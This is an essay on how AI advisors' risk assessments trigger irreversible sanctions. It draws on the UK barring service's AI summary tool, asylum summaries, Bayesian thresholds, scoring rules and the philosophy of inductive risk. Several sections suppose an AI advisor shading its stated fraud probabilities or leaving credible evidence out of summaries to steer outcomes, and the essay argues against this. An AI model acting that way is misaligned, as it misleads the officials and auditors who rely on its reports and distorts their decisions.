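# How an AI Advisor Should Behave When Its Assessment Can Trigger an Irreversible Sanction

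## How a risk assessment becomes a sanction that cannot be undone

An AI advisor is a model that assesses a person or a firm but does not impose penalties itself. Someone else, or an automatic rule, imposes them based on the assessment. For example, an agency bars a care worker from the profession, a ministry blacklists a supplier, or a bank closes an account. Some of these penalties are irreversible, meaning that overturning them later does not undo all of the harm. The question is whether an advisor that knows its answer can trigger such a penalty should answer as it would if no penalty were at stake, or whether the stakes should change its answer.

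### A summary on top of the file

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a public body under Britain's Home Office, keeps two lists of people who may not work with children or with vulnerable adults. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, including 6,431 added in the year to March 2026, according to the DBS's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). Most cases that call for judgement start as a referral, typically from an employer who has dismissed someone over harm or a risk of harm. Since this autumn, caseworkers have received an AI-written summary with each of these referrals.

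British public bodies have to publish a record of the algorithms they use, and in mid-October 2026 the DBS published one for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the record at length. The tool reads the evidence documents in a referral and produces a PDF of the key information, citing the source of each point. It uses three models, all on Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform. GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone may download and run, writes the text. Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 searches for relevant passages, and a small Nvidia Nemotron model captions images. The summary appears on every case that arrives through the online portal, which now carries more than 80% of referrals. About 16 triage caseworkers, who take the first look at cases, receive some 1,200 a month, or 75 each, which is three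 to four per working day.

Before launch, the DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, then on roughly 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if the tool had summarised all the real cases without fault, a sample of that size could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 2%, or some 25 faulty summaries a month at the present caseload.

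According to the official record, "the tool will not be making any automated decisions", and triage caseworkers review the evidence as they did before. The DBS also recorded five risks. One is that caseworkers "may place undue reliance on AI generated summaries", for which the listed remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Another is that a summary may contain inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions. To address this, the DBS relies on the citations, human verification and sampling, and two automated checks. One checks whether each statement follows from the evidence, and the other checks whether the text stays based on the passages that the search retrieved.

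Illingworth points out that neither automated check tests whether the search retrieved the right passages. A summary can miss a whole page of the referral and still be faithful to the passages retrieved, pass both checks, and have citations that all resolve correctly. Only a person who reads the whole file would notice the omission, and the DBS has released nothing on whether people using the summaries do so. The agency's corporate register rated "failure to manage exposure to new technologies, including AI" red at both the start and the end of the last financial year, but that rating covers the whole organisation and is only weak evidence about this tool.

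### Assessment, rule, sanction

The assessment, in this case a summary, is the first of three things that are easy to confuse. The tool gives no risk score and recommends nothing, but its summary is still a weak form of assessment because it determines which facts the caseworker sees first and which stay on page 47 of the file.

The downstream rule is the procedure, human or automatic, that turns the advisor's output into a sanction or no sanction. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *DBS referrals guide* sets out five stages for an ordinary case, and at each one the caseworker must either find enough justification to continue or close the case. The caseworker first checks that the case falls within the agency's legal powers. The caseworker then gathers evidence from others, because the DBS has no power to investigate, and decides whether the harmful conduct happened "on the balance of probabilities"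 (more likely than not). A structured assessment of future risk may follow, covering factors in the person's disposition, thinking, emotions and behaviour. If a bar still looks appropriate, the DBS sends the person a "minded to bar" letter with the evidence it has relied on, and the person has eight weeks to reply. After that, the caseworker makes the final decision, which includes considering whether a less restrictive measure would meet the risk.

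The caseworker uses the summary at triage, the first stage, so the effect of a mistake depends on its direction. A false alarm pushes the case towards later stages, where people look at the evidence again and the accused can answer, but false reassurance can end the case at triage, with nobody due to look again. Illingworth therefore worries more that the tool will help clear a dangerous person than that it will help bar an innocent one.

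Other rules leave much less room for judgement. For some offences, the law requires the DBS to list the offender, with no right of appeal. For others, the DBS must list anyone who makes no representations in time. Outside government, a rule may be a single line of code that suspends every account whose score passes 0.8. The same model output can be a minor input under one rule and decisive under another, and an operator can replace the rule without changing the model. An advisor may therefore not know what effect its assessment will have unless someone tells it.

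The last element is the sanction. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) says in its guide that the decision to bar must not "be tarnished by any desire to act as a sanction or punishment", since the purpose is to protect. That fairly describes the motive, but the effect on the person is much the same whatever the motive. A bar lasts indefinitely, and the DBS's *Information for individuals that have been referred to DBS* warns that a barred person commits a crime by doing, or even seeking, the work in question. An employer who knowingly hires a barred person for such work also breaks the law.

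Any such pipeline can produce two kinds of error. A wrongful sanction is imposed on someone who did not meet the grounds for it, and a missed case is someone who met the grounds but was not sanctioned.

### What an appeal gives back

A barred person can appeal within three months, with a tribunal's permission, but only on the ground that the DBS made a mistake of law or a mistake in a finding of fact on which it based the bar. In the year to March 2026, 260 appeals closed. The bar stood in 152 of them. In another 70, the DBS took the person off the lists after receiving new information, which does not necessarily mean that the original decision was wrong. The decision was more clearly wrong in the remaining 38, of which the DBS conceded 26 as indefensible and lost 12 at a full hearing.

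These numbers do not give an error rate for barring because they leave out people who cannot get permission, cannot face a tribunal or have no right of appeal. The DBS reports a quality rate of 99.94%, but this counts as wrong only those closed cases that someone later deemed to have an incorrect outcome, so it also misses errors that nobody discovered.

People who win an appeal against a bar cannot get back the time they lost. In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), the Upper Tribunal judge found in July 2025 that the bar involved mistakes of fact and material mistakes of law, and ordered the DBS to decide again. The case has a 2023 number, so the order came at least eighteen months after it began. The harm also usually starts before the bar. An employer's duty to refer arises when it has removed the worker, or would have done so had the worker not left, so the job has usually gone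 before the DBS opens the file. Fewer than half of the cases that reach the "minded to bar" stage close within nine months.

Some effects of a sanction are harder to reverse than others, and the right to appeal only ensures that the easiest one, the change in legal status, can be undone. A clerk can do that by deleting a name from a list. Lost pay can be recovered in part where the law provides for compensation. A career gap is harder to repair, and a person's reputation among former colleagues and parents may never recover, because not everyone who heard about the bar will hear that it was lifted.

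Losing the right to live in a country is harder to reverse. The Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) by the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group. One tool summarises the claimant's interview. The Home Office checked 203 of those summaries and 45 failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). The Open Rights Group found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool produced between April and July. A failed summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong refusal, because the interview transcript still exists. But if the state wrongly sends a claimant back to a country that persecutes them, a later correction may come too late to help.

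Someone also has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. Asylum claimants do not learn that a model summarised their case and do not see the summary. The DBS promises to enclose the documents on which it bases a "minded to bar" letter, but it made that promise years before it had the tool, and it is unclear whether the AI summary counts as one of them. The problem extends beyond these two agencies. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes evidence that AI systems flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and that people often do not know AI played a part in what happens to them.

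### Why most of the flagged can be innocent

Neither British tool issues a number, which makes it hard to say exactly what a good answer from either would be. An invented example is easier to reason about. Suppose a government department screens 10,000 suppliers for fraud, and that 100 of them are in fact fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent suppliers and 2% of the honest ones. Those rates sound respectable. Here is what they produce:

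| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 198 flagged honest suppliers are false positives, and the 10 unflagged fraudulent ones are false negatives. These errors become wrongful sanctions and missed cases only if the department uses the flags to decide which suppliers to debar. If it debars every flagged supplier, 198 of the 288 debarred, or 69%, will have done nothing wrong.

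The cause is the base rate, the share of fraudulent suppliers in the whole pool, which is 1%. Honest suppliers outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of error among them yields more flags than a high rate of success among the fraudulent. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly. The probability that a flagged supplier is fraudulent is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.3125.

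If the base rate were 10%, about 83% of the suppliers flagged by the same model would have committed fraud. The department therefore needs an estimate of how common fraud is among the suppliers being screened, as well as the vendor's accuracy figures, to judge how likely a flagged supplier is to have committed fraud.

A flag is a crude report because it doesn't distinguish a borderline case from a blatant one. A model can instead state a probability for each supplier. These probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. But calibration alone isn't enough, since a model that assigned every supplier 1% would be perfectly calibrated in this pool and still useless. The department wants a calibrated model that also separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

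Suppose the 288 flagged suppliers fall into two groups. The model gives 40 of them a 0.975 probability of fraud, and 39 of those 40 are fraudulent. It gives the other 248 a probability of about 0.21, and 51 of them are fraudulent. Both groups received the same flag. Whether the difference between them matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The sanction threshold

Let p be the probability that a supplier is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a wrongful sanction and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. If the department debars the supplier, it goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Debarring is the cheaper course when

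(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the sanction threshold. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the general version, in which correct decisions may also have costs.

Now suppose a wrongful debarment does 20 units of harm, because it ruins an honest firm, and a missed fraud does 1. The threshold for debarment is then 20/21, or about 0.952. The average probability for flagged suppliers is 0.31, far below that threshold. If the department debars every flagged supplier, the wrongful sanctions do 198 × 20 units of harm and the missed frauds do 10, for a total of 3,970. If it ignores the model and debars nobody, the total is 100. If it debars only the 40 suppliers at 0.975, it wrongs one firm and misses 61 frauds, for a total of 81. The model is therefore useful, but only if the department applies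 the right threshold to its probabilities.

A yes-or-no answer takes that choice away. Any system that gives such answers has an operating point, which is the balance its answers imply between false positives and false negatives. The flag in the example includes suppliers with a probability of 0.21. Debarring a firm at that probability makes sense only if a wrongful sanction is at most about a quarter as bad as a missed case, when in fact it is twenty times as bad. That one-quarter ratio was built into the flag, and nobody in the department may have chosen it.

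The possibility of appeal lets the department be much less careful only if wrongful debarments are almost always overturned and suppliers then recover almost all of their loss. Let r be the chance that an appeal overturns a wrongful debarment, and s the share of the loss that the supplier then recovers. The average loss from a wrongful debarment falls from 20 to 20 × (1 − rs). With r at 0.4 and s at 0.5, the average loss is 16, and the threshold moves from 0.952 to 0.941. Even if every wrongly debarred firm won its appeal, recovering half of the loss would leave the threshold at 0.909. With r and s both at 0.95, the threshold drops to about 0.66.

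An irreversible sanction does not always call for a high threshold. The formula depends on how bad a wrongful sanction is relative to a missed case, and a missed case can be irreversible too. An undetected fraudster costs a department money, but a person whom the DBS fails to bar may go on to abuse a child. If an agency judged a missed case four times as bad as a wrongful bar, its threshold would be 0.2, even if the bar were permanent. A standard of "more likely than not" corresponds to 0.5, which is the right threshold only when the two errors are equally bad. The DBS uses that standard to decide whether the conduct took place, and weighs the consequences separately when it decides whether a bar is appropriate.

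The derivation also assumes just two options. Real institutions usually have a third, such as an audit, a temporary suspension or a request for more documents. When this third option imposes little burden, it will often be better than the other two across the wide middle range of probabilities. Someone also has to put numbers on the losses, which means judging whose losses count for how much. A model has no special authority to make that judgement, though the downstream rule, if the model has access to it, may make it quite clear that the judgement was made badly.

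An advisor in that position can respond in four ways. It can report the same calibrated probability regardless of the consequences and let the people accountable for the sanction set the threshold. It can require stronger evidence before giving an answer that would trigger a permanent penalty. It can abstain by declining to give a verdict, or escalate by passing the case, with reasons, to a person or body that will decide it. Or it can answer as usual while the institution provides the safeguard through the design of the downstream rule and through review and appeal.

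## The case for reporting the same probability whatever follows

Suppose an advisor reads a supplier's file and puts the probability of fraud at 0.96. On the simplest view of its duties, it should report 0.96 both to an agency that is about to ban the supplier permanently and to a researcher who has no power over anyone. The probability depends on the evidence, which is the same in both cases. Deciding what to do about it is a separate task for whoever is responsible for the ban, a division of labour much older than AI.

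### A vaccine for a child or a monkey

In the early 1950s several philosophers argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must first decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement about its uses, but concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting any.

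Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of live virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on what the vaccine is for, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A doctor may be about to inoculate a child, while a vet may be about to inoculate a pet monkey. The same probability could justify injecting the monkey but not the child, so a scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe serves one of them badly. Jeffrey also considered the cautious option of always applying the most demanding user's standard, but rejected it because the verdict would then be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist instead reports the same probability to the doctor and the vet, each can decide correctly.

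An AI advisor is even more exposed to this problem, since its output is so easy to copy to another office. Suppose it puts a supplier's probability of fraud at 0.40. A department considering permanent debarment should not debar the supplier, because 0.40 is below the threshold of 0.952 worked out above. An auditor choosing whom to visit has a threshold of only 0.1, because a needless visit does 1 unit of harm and a fraud that escapes audit does 9, so the auditor should visit. If the advisor had instead reported 0.05 to avoid triggering debarment, the department's decision would have been the same, but the auditor would not have visited.

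Jeffrey saw problems with the position. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, it would be hard to follow in practice, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, whose textbooks print laws without probabilities. The philosopher Richard Rudner also objected that settling on a probability is itself a kind of acceptance. The need for that theory is somewhat less of a problem for an advisor than for a physicist, because an advisor handles thousands of similar cases, and someone can check its probabilities in those where the truth later comes out.

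### Why an honest number pays

Calibration backs Jeffrey's argument with two guarantees, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) sets out. They hold for any user, whatever losses that user faces. The first, "no surprises," is that users' average loss equals the loss they calculate in advance by taking the probabilities at face value. The second, "no regrets," is that no other way of turning the probabilities into actions would have done better on average than taking them at face value. Users do not have to know how the model works or what its developer cared about.

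Getting a model to report honestly is a matter of how one scores it. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty based on the stated probability and on what then happened. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such rules as encouraging forecasters both to assess carefully and to be honest. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud. If the forecaster believes p and reports x, the expected penalty is

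p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when x = p. If a model's probability is 0.96, its expected penalty is 0.0384 when it reports 0.96 and 0.0505 when it reports 0.85.

A proper score already accounts for the losses from wrong decisions, even if its formula doesn't list them. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses of imaginary users, each acting at a different probability threshold. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the Brier score weights all these users equally, while the logarithmic score gives a user with threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is about five and a half times as large at 0.952 as at 0.5. Designers can also choose the weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty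 Quantification* (2026) describes a family of scores that concentrates on high or low thresholds and stays strictly proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight. So if a model's reports will be used to decide permanent bans, its developer can penalise mistakes around 0.952 more heavily, and the model will still score best by reporting its actual probability estimate.

This only works if the score is the only incentive. If training also rewards answers that users like, or that lead to gentler outcomes, the report that earns the most reward may no longer be the honest one.

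### Counting the same harm twice

The agency's threshold of 0.952 already accounts for the harm to innocent firms, because the agency judged a wrongful debarment 20 times as bad as a missed fraud. If 100 suppliers each have a true fraud probability of 0.96, debarring them all wrongs 4 honest firms, which is as bad as missing 80 frauds. Sparing them all misses 96 frauds, so the agency should debar them, though the margin is narrow. If an advisor lowers its estimate to 0.85 because debarment is permanent, all 100 fall below the threshold. The agency then spares 96 probable offenders to protect 4 honest firms, because the advisor has counted the harm to those firms a second time.

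The loss in this example is modest because 0.96 is close to the threshold, but the damage is greater if the advisor shades habitually. In odds, 0.96 is 24 to 1 and 0.85 is about 5.7 to 1, so the advisor has divided the odds by 4.2. If it does this for every supplier, the agency will debar only those whose true odds exceed about 85 to 1, a probability of 0.988. The advisor has then in effect replaced the agency's judgment that a wrongful debarment is 20 times as bad as a missed fraud with its own ratio of 85. If it divided the odds by the full 20, applying the agency's ratio a second time, the effective threshold would rise to 400 to 1, or 0.9975.

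Officials eventually notice that 96% of the suppliers rated 0.85 turn out to be fraudulent, and they lower the threshold to about 0.825, which restores the original decisions. But an auditor who hasn't been told about the shading still reads 0.85 as 0.85. The new threshold is also safe only while the shading stays constant. If the vendor ships a version that does not shade, or a file reaches the advisor without the sentence that mentions debarment, an unshaded 0.85 will exceed the lowered threshold. The agency will then wrongly sanction some of the innocent firms that the shading was supposed to protect, even though debarring at that probability has an expected cost of 3 units, against 0.85 for leaving the firm alone.

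Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives a general economic account of why this kind of communication becomes less informative. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their aims differ, the receiver cannot take precise messages at face value, because the sender would exploit that trust. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which interval the true value falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when their aims are closer.

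A standard example shows the loss. In it, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its estimate to match the true value, while the sender wants that estimate to be 0.1 too low. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and the receiver's best estimate after the higher one is 0.85. An agency with a threshold of 0.952 could therefore never identify a supplier above it, even though the sender's aims differ from its own by only 0.1.

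The comparison with AI is imperfect because the game assumes a sender that adapts to the receiver, while an AI advisor may have a fixed bias that the agency can measure and correct. The result applies more strongly when the advisor knows the decision rule that uses its output. If such an advisor learns that the threshold has dropped to 0.825, it has the same reason to shade its reported probability again.

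### Calibrated for which decisions?

Checking calibration is fairly easy for a question with two answers, given enough cases with known outcomes. It is much harder when an advisor spreads its probability over several explanations, such as fraud, a clerical error, a stolen identity or a dispute about quality. Full calibration requires that, among all cases given the same set of probabilities, each explanation is correct as often as its probability implies. The number of possible sets and the amount of data needed to check them both grow exponentially with the number of explanations.

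Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a standard that asks for less. Their decision calibration starts from a list of decisions that people will actually make with the predictions. Each comes with a loss function, which gives the cost of every action under every outcome. The predictions are decision-calibrated for that list if, for each loss function ℓ and each decision rule δ on it,

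E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))].

Here p̂ is the prediction, Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the prediction. The left side is the average loss a user would calculate by trusting the model, and the right side is the average loss the user suffers. Decision calibration is the same as full calibration when the list contains every conceivable loss function and rule, but the amount of data needed becomes manageable when the list contains only decisions among a limited number of actions.

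Zhao and colleagues showed the difference with a classifier trained on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, which was right about 90% of the time. They imagined a hospital that uses the classifier's probabilities to decide whether to treat each patient. The hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the losses predicted from those probabilities. After the researchers recalibrated the model for decisions, actual and predicted losses nearly matched. In a further test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, recalibration reduced both the average gap and the largest one, and accuracy rose slightly.

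An agency that only decides whether to debar, with a threshold of 0.952, can therefore check just whether the average prediction matches the share of suppliers who are fraudulent, both above the threshold and below it. If it does, the agency's forecast of its own losses will be right, even if the model confuses suppliers at 0.3 with suppliers at 0.6. An auditor with a threshold of 0.1 gets no such assurance unless the developer also checks the predictions above and below 0.1. Decision calibration thus lets the stakes determine where a developer looks for errors, without giving the advisor a reason to raise or lower the probability it reports.

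The guarantee still holds only on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot extend it to each patient, and likewise an agency cannot extend it to each supplier. In the screening example, one of the 40 suppliers at 0.975 was honest, and even perfect calibration could not have identified it. Real forecasts also tend to be only partly calibrated, and *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) finds that the link between calibration and good decisions then quickly breaks down. The paper examines how decision-makers should adapt their actions to how reliable the forecasts are. That leaves caution to the user of the forecast, consistent with the line Jeffrey draws.

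### When the prediction changes the outcome

Whether Jeffrey's vaccine contains live virus doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, but predictions about people and firms can change the outcomes they predict. If a bank closes a supplier's account because a model forecast insolvency, the closure may cause the insolvency. Researchers call such predictions performative, and they make it unclear what an honest probability refers to.

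In a famous case from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The rating was accurate because doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low scores, it would have taken away the treatment that made the scores low. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) uses this case and one about unemployment to examine what modellers owe to the people who act on their predictions.

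Zezulka and Genin argue against choosing predictions for their good effects, even if predictions shape the world. They give two reasons, the first of which is trust. They imagine job-centre staff in Graz who reserve training places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. Modellers who want more women to get training start labelling more women as moderate risks. This works until the staff notice that the ratings have shifted, suspect that the model understates risk, and reserve the places for people it rates as low risk, who are more often men. The staff respond much as the agency with the lowered threshold did, but here the response undoes the modellers' effort to get more women into training.

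The second reason is that skewed predictions are useless in an argument between people who want different things. One official may want training to go to those who need it most, another to those who will gain most from it. If the predictions are skewed to suit the first official's values, the second has no reason to accept them as evidence, and neither can work out what would be lost under the other's policy. An advisor that shades its probabilities towards leniency creates the same problem. An official who thinks the agency too harsh and one who thinks it too soft would be arguing over a number already skewed towards the first official's view.

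Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcome under each available action. They point out that "high risk" can mean high whatever you do, high unless you intervene, or high if you carry on as usual, and that each calls for a different response. Predicting the outcome both with and without the intervention removes this ambiguity. Zezulka and Genin call predictions decision-supportive if they let a person judge the options by her own values, and discourse-supportive if they also let her judge the options by the values of people she disagrees with.

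Debarment fits this scheme well. Consider two suppliers, with invented probabilities for the next three years:

| | Fraud, not listed | Fraud, listed | Insolvency, not listed | Insolvency, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Supplier B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Both firms might have an ordinary risk score of 0.30. But listing A would prevent a lot of fraud, while B's owner would mostly carry on through another company. In both cases listing raises the chance of insolvency by 0.55. For A it lowers the chance of fraud by 0.25, so on these two outcomes alone listing is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a fraud is more than 2.2 times as bad as an insolvency. For B the threshold is 11 times. An official who puts the ratio at 4 and one who puts it at 1 will agree to leave B alone but disagree about A, and they can see that their disagreement is over how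 bad a fraud is relative to an insolvency. Sometimes there is no such dispute to settle. In earlier work on Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that giving training to the people at highest risk narrowed the gap between men and women without raising overall unemployment, because those people benefited more from it.

These predictions are harder to make than an ordinary score. They require records of similar firms that were and were not listed, and an assumption that nothing missing from the records explains the difference in their behavior. An agency that lists every firm above a threshold never learns what those firms would have done if they had not been listed. The predictions are also unnecessary for part of the question, because listing cannot change whether a supplier committed fraud last year, and a single probability is enough there. The Disclosure and Barring Service's procedure already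 treats past conduct and future risk as separate questions.

Some AI researchers want to build Jeffrey's separation into the model itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose central component only estimates probabilities. It learns from a fixed set of data, and no part of its training depends on what happens after its predictions are released. It can still forecast the effects of releasing them, if asked. A separate, auditable layer of code uses those forecasts to decide whether to release an answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm. The user therefore gets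 no prediction, but the predictor's estimate stays at 55%.

This approach appeals to a debarring agency because concern about harm can block an answer without distorting it. But it is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that prepares the training data must achieve and leave the algorithm for later. Their safety argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by lack of data, or misuse by the people who receive the predictions. It shows that separating the assessment from the decision to block it is coherent, but not that a model now reading referrals maintains that separation.

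### Labels, summaries and rules that nobody watches

This assumes that the advisor reports a probability. Many advisors instead give a label, such as "fraudulent", which has a probability threshold built into it. That threshold often results from how the developer chose to evaluate the model. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that picking a model for its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. They used an AI model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers, while proper scores such as Brier's were rare. An agency that debars on the label from such a model may debar at a probability of 0.51 when, by its own weighting of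 the two errors, it should wait for 0.952.

Jeffrey's argument supports different advice when an operator insists on a bare "debar" or "do not debar". He allowed that a scientist could take on the job of deciding separately for each user, with that user's values. The advisor then has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be when it picks the label, because nobody can do so afterwards. An advisor that knows how its agency weighs those mistakes should therefore say "do not debar" at 0.94, and tell the auditor to visit at the same probability. This isn't double counting, because each user's values are applied once. Printing the probability beside the label is better still, because a third office can then ignore the label and use the probability.

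A written summary, like those Disclosure and Barring Service caseworkers now receive, is a harder case because it must leave out most of a long referral, and what is relevant depends partly on the decision. Someone considering a bar needs to know whether supervision would control the risk, but someone checking dates does not. The decision may therefore affect which topics the summary covers, but it should not affect how the summary balances the evidence. Leaving out a credible witness because a bar is permanent distorts the assessment, just as reporting 0.96 as 0.85 does. The omission is also harder to detect, because an agency can compare a series of reported probabilities with what later came to light but has no similar check for missing evidence.

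The view is weakest where the second half of Jeffrey's division of labour is missing. The doctor and the vet each weigh their own risks, but code that suspends every account scoring above 0.8 does no such weighing, and the promise of "no regrets" covers only users who choose the best action for their costs. Honest scores still leave the rule open to criticism. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrongful suspension is 4 times as bad as a missed case, and anyone who thinks it is closer to 20 times as bad can challenge the threshold. That may get the rule changed for later customers, but it does little for those whose accounts the rule has already closed. The argument for demanding stronger evidence starts from the harm to these customers.

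## The case for demanding stronger evidence when the sanction is permanent

Suppose an agency permanently blacklists every supplier that its advisor rates above 0.5, the software's default threshold. As before, ruining an honest firm does 20 units of harm and missing a fraudulent one does 1. The advisor honestly puts one firm's probability of fraud at 0.8. Listing the firm has an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of 0.8 units, but the agency lists it because its rating is above 0.5. Over 100 such files, the agency ruins 20 honest firms and does 400 units of harm, when listing none of the firms would have done 80.

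The worry about double counting doesn't apply here, because a threshold of 0.5 gives the ruin of an honest firm no more weight than a missed fraud. An advisor that knows the rule and reports 0.8 can foresee that the sanction will follow. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether people who supply assessments must consider such consequences.

### How sure is sure enough

Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) is the classic statement of the argument that Jeffrey was answering. Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves deciding how bad a mistake would be, so scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science, and not only as citizens.

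Rudner compares a drug that may contain a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles. We would want to be much surer that a dose of the drug is not lethal than that the buckles are free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they chose that threshold and not a higher one. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

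The argument applies to an advisor that has to give a verdict. The advisor should be more certain before writing "fraudulent" when that verdict will close a business than when it will prompt a phone call. Jeffrey proposed reporting probabilities instead, but Rudner had already rejected that option, arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis.

That reply is the weakest part of his case. An advisor's estimate of 0.8 can be wrong, and the advisor has to stop checking at some point. The stakes should affect when it stops, because a second review of the file is worth more when a firm's survival depends on it. But if both reviews give 0.8, the stakes don't justify lowering the estimate to 0.6.

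Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the defence concerns how advisors have to report. If the agency's screen offers only "low", "medium" and "high", an advisor who estimates a probability of 0.8 must pick one of these words, and each risks a different mistake.

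### Judgements underneath the number

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of cancer in rats dosed with dioxins, which regulators came to rely on. Pathologists have since examined the same rat liver slides twice more and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the latest count, in 1990. The seven pathologists who did it could not agree on how to classify the growths, even under standards meant to make this clearer, and settled the matter by majority vote.

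A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will tend to understate the danger of dioxins and harm public health, while one who calls them all malignant will tend to overstate it and burden industry. Hiding which slides came from which rats would not fully solve the problem, because the livers of the rats on higher doses showed other signs of poisoning. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to weigh the consequences of error themselves, since a regulator who sees only the final tumour rate cannot do it for them. She answers Jeffrey with this argument and with the point that scientists' statements carry authority and scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable damage if those statements are wrong.

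Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence someone should require, but are never evidence themselves. For example, a pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants to see one is making an error.

As an AI advisor reads a file, it makes many similar judgements, such as whether two matching invoices are a clerical duplicate or a fraud, or whether the J. Smith in a court record is the supplier's director. Often it can include its doubt in its answer, which is better than leaning one way. Suppose the case depends on a signature that has a 0.7 probability of being forged. The probability of fraud is 0.97 if the signature is forged and 0.40 if it is genuine, which gives 0.80 overall. An advisor that gave the firm the benefit of the doubt would report 0.40, and one that assumed the worst would report 0.97. In either case, the agency would not learn from the number that the signature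 matters.

If the agency does know, it can have the signature tested. It should list the firm if the signature is forged, since the probability of 0.97 is above the proper threshold of 0.952, and leave the firm alone otherwise. With a conclusive test, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, compared with 0.80 for leaving the firm alone without testing. The test is therefore worth running if it adds less than 0.26 units of loss. Douglas's argument keeps some force because a long file contains too many doubts to report, so the advisor still has to choose which ones to mention. The sanction can guide that choice without distorting anything, because the doubts that matter most are those that could move the probability across the threshold.

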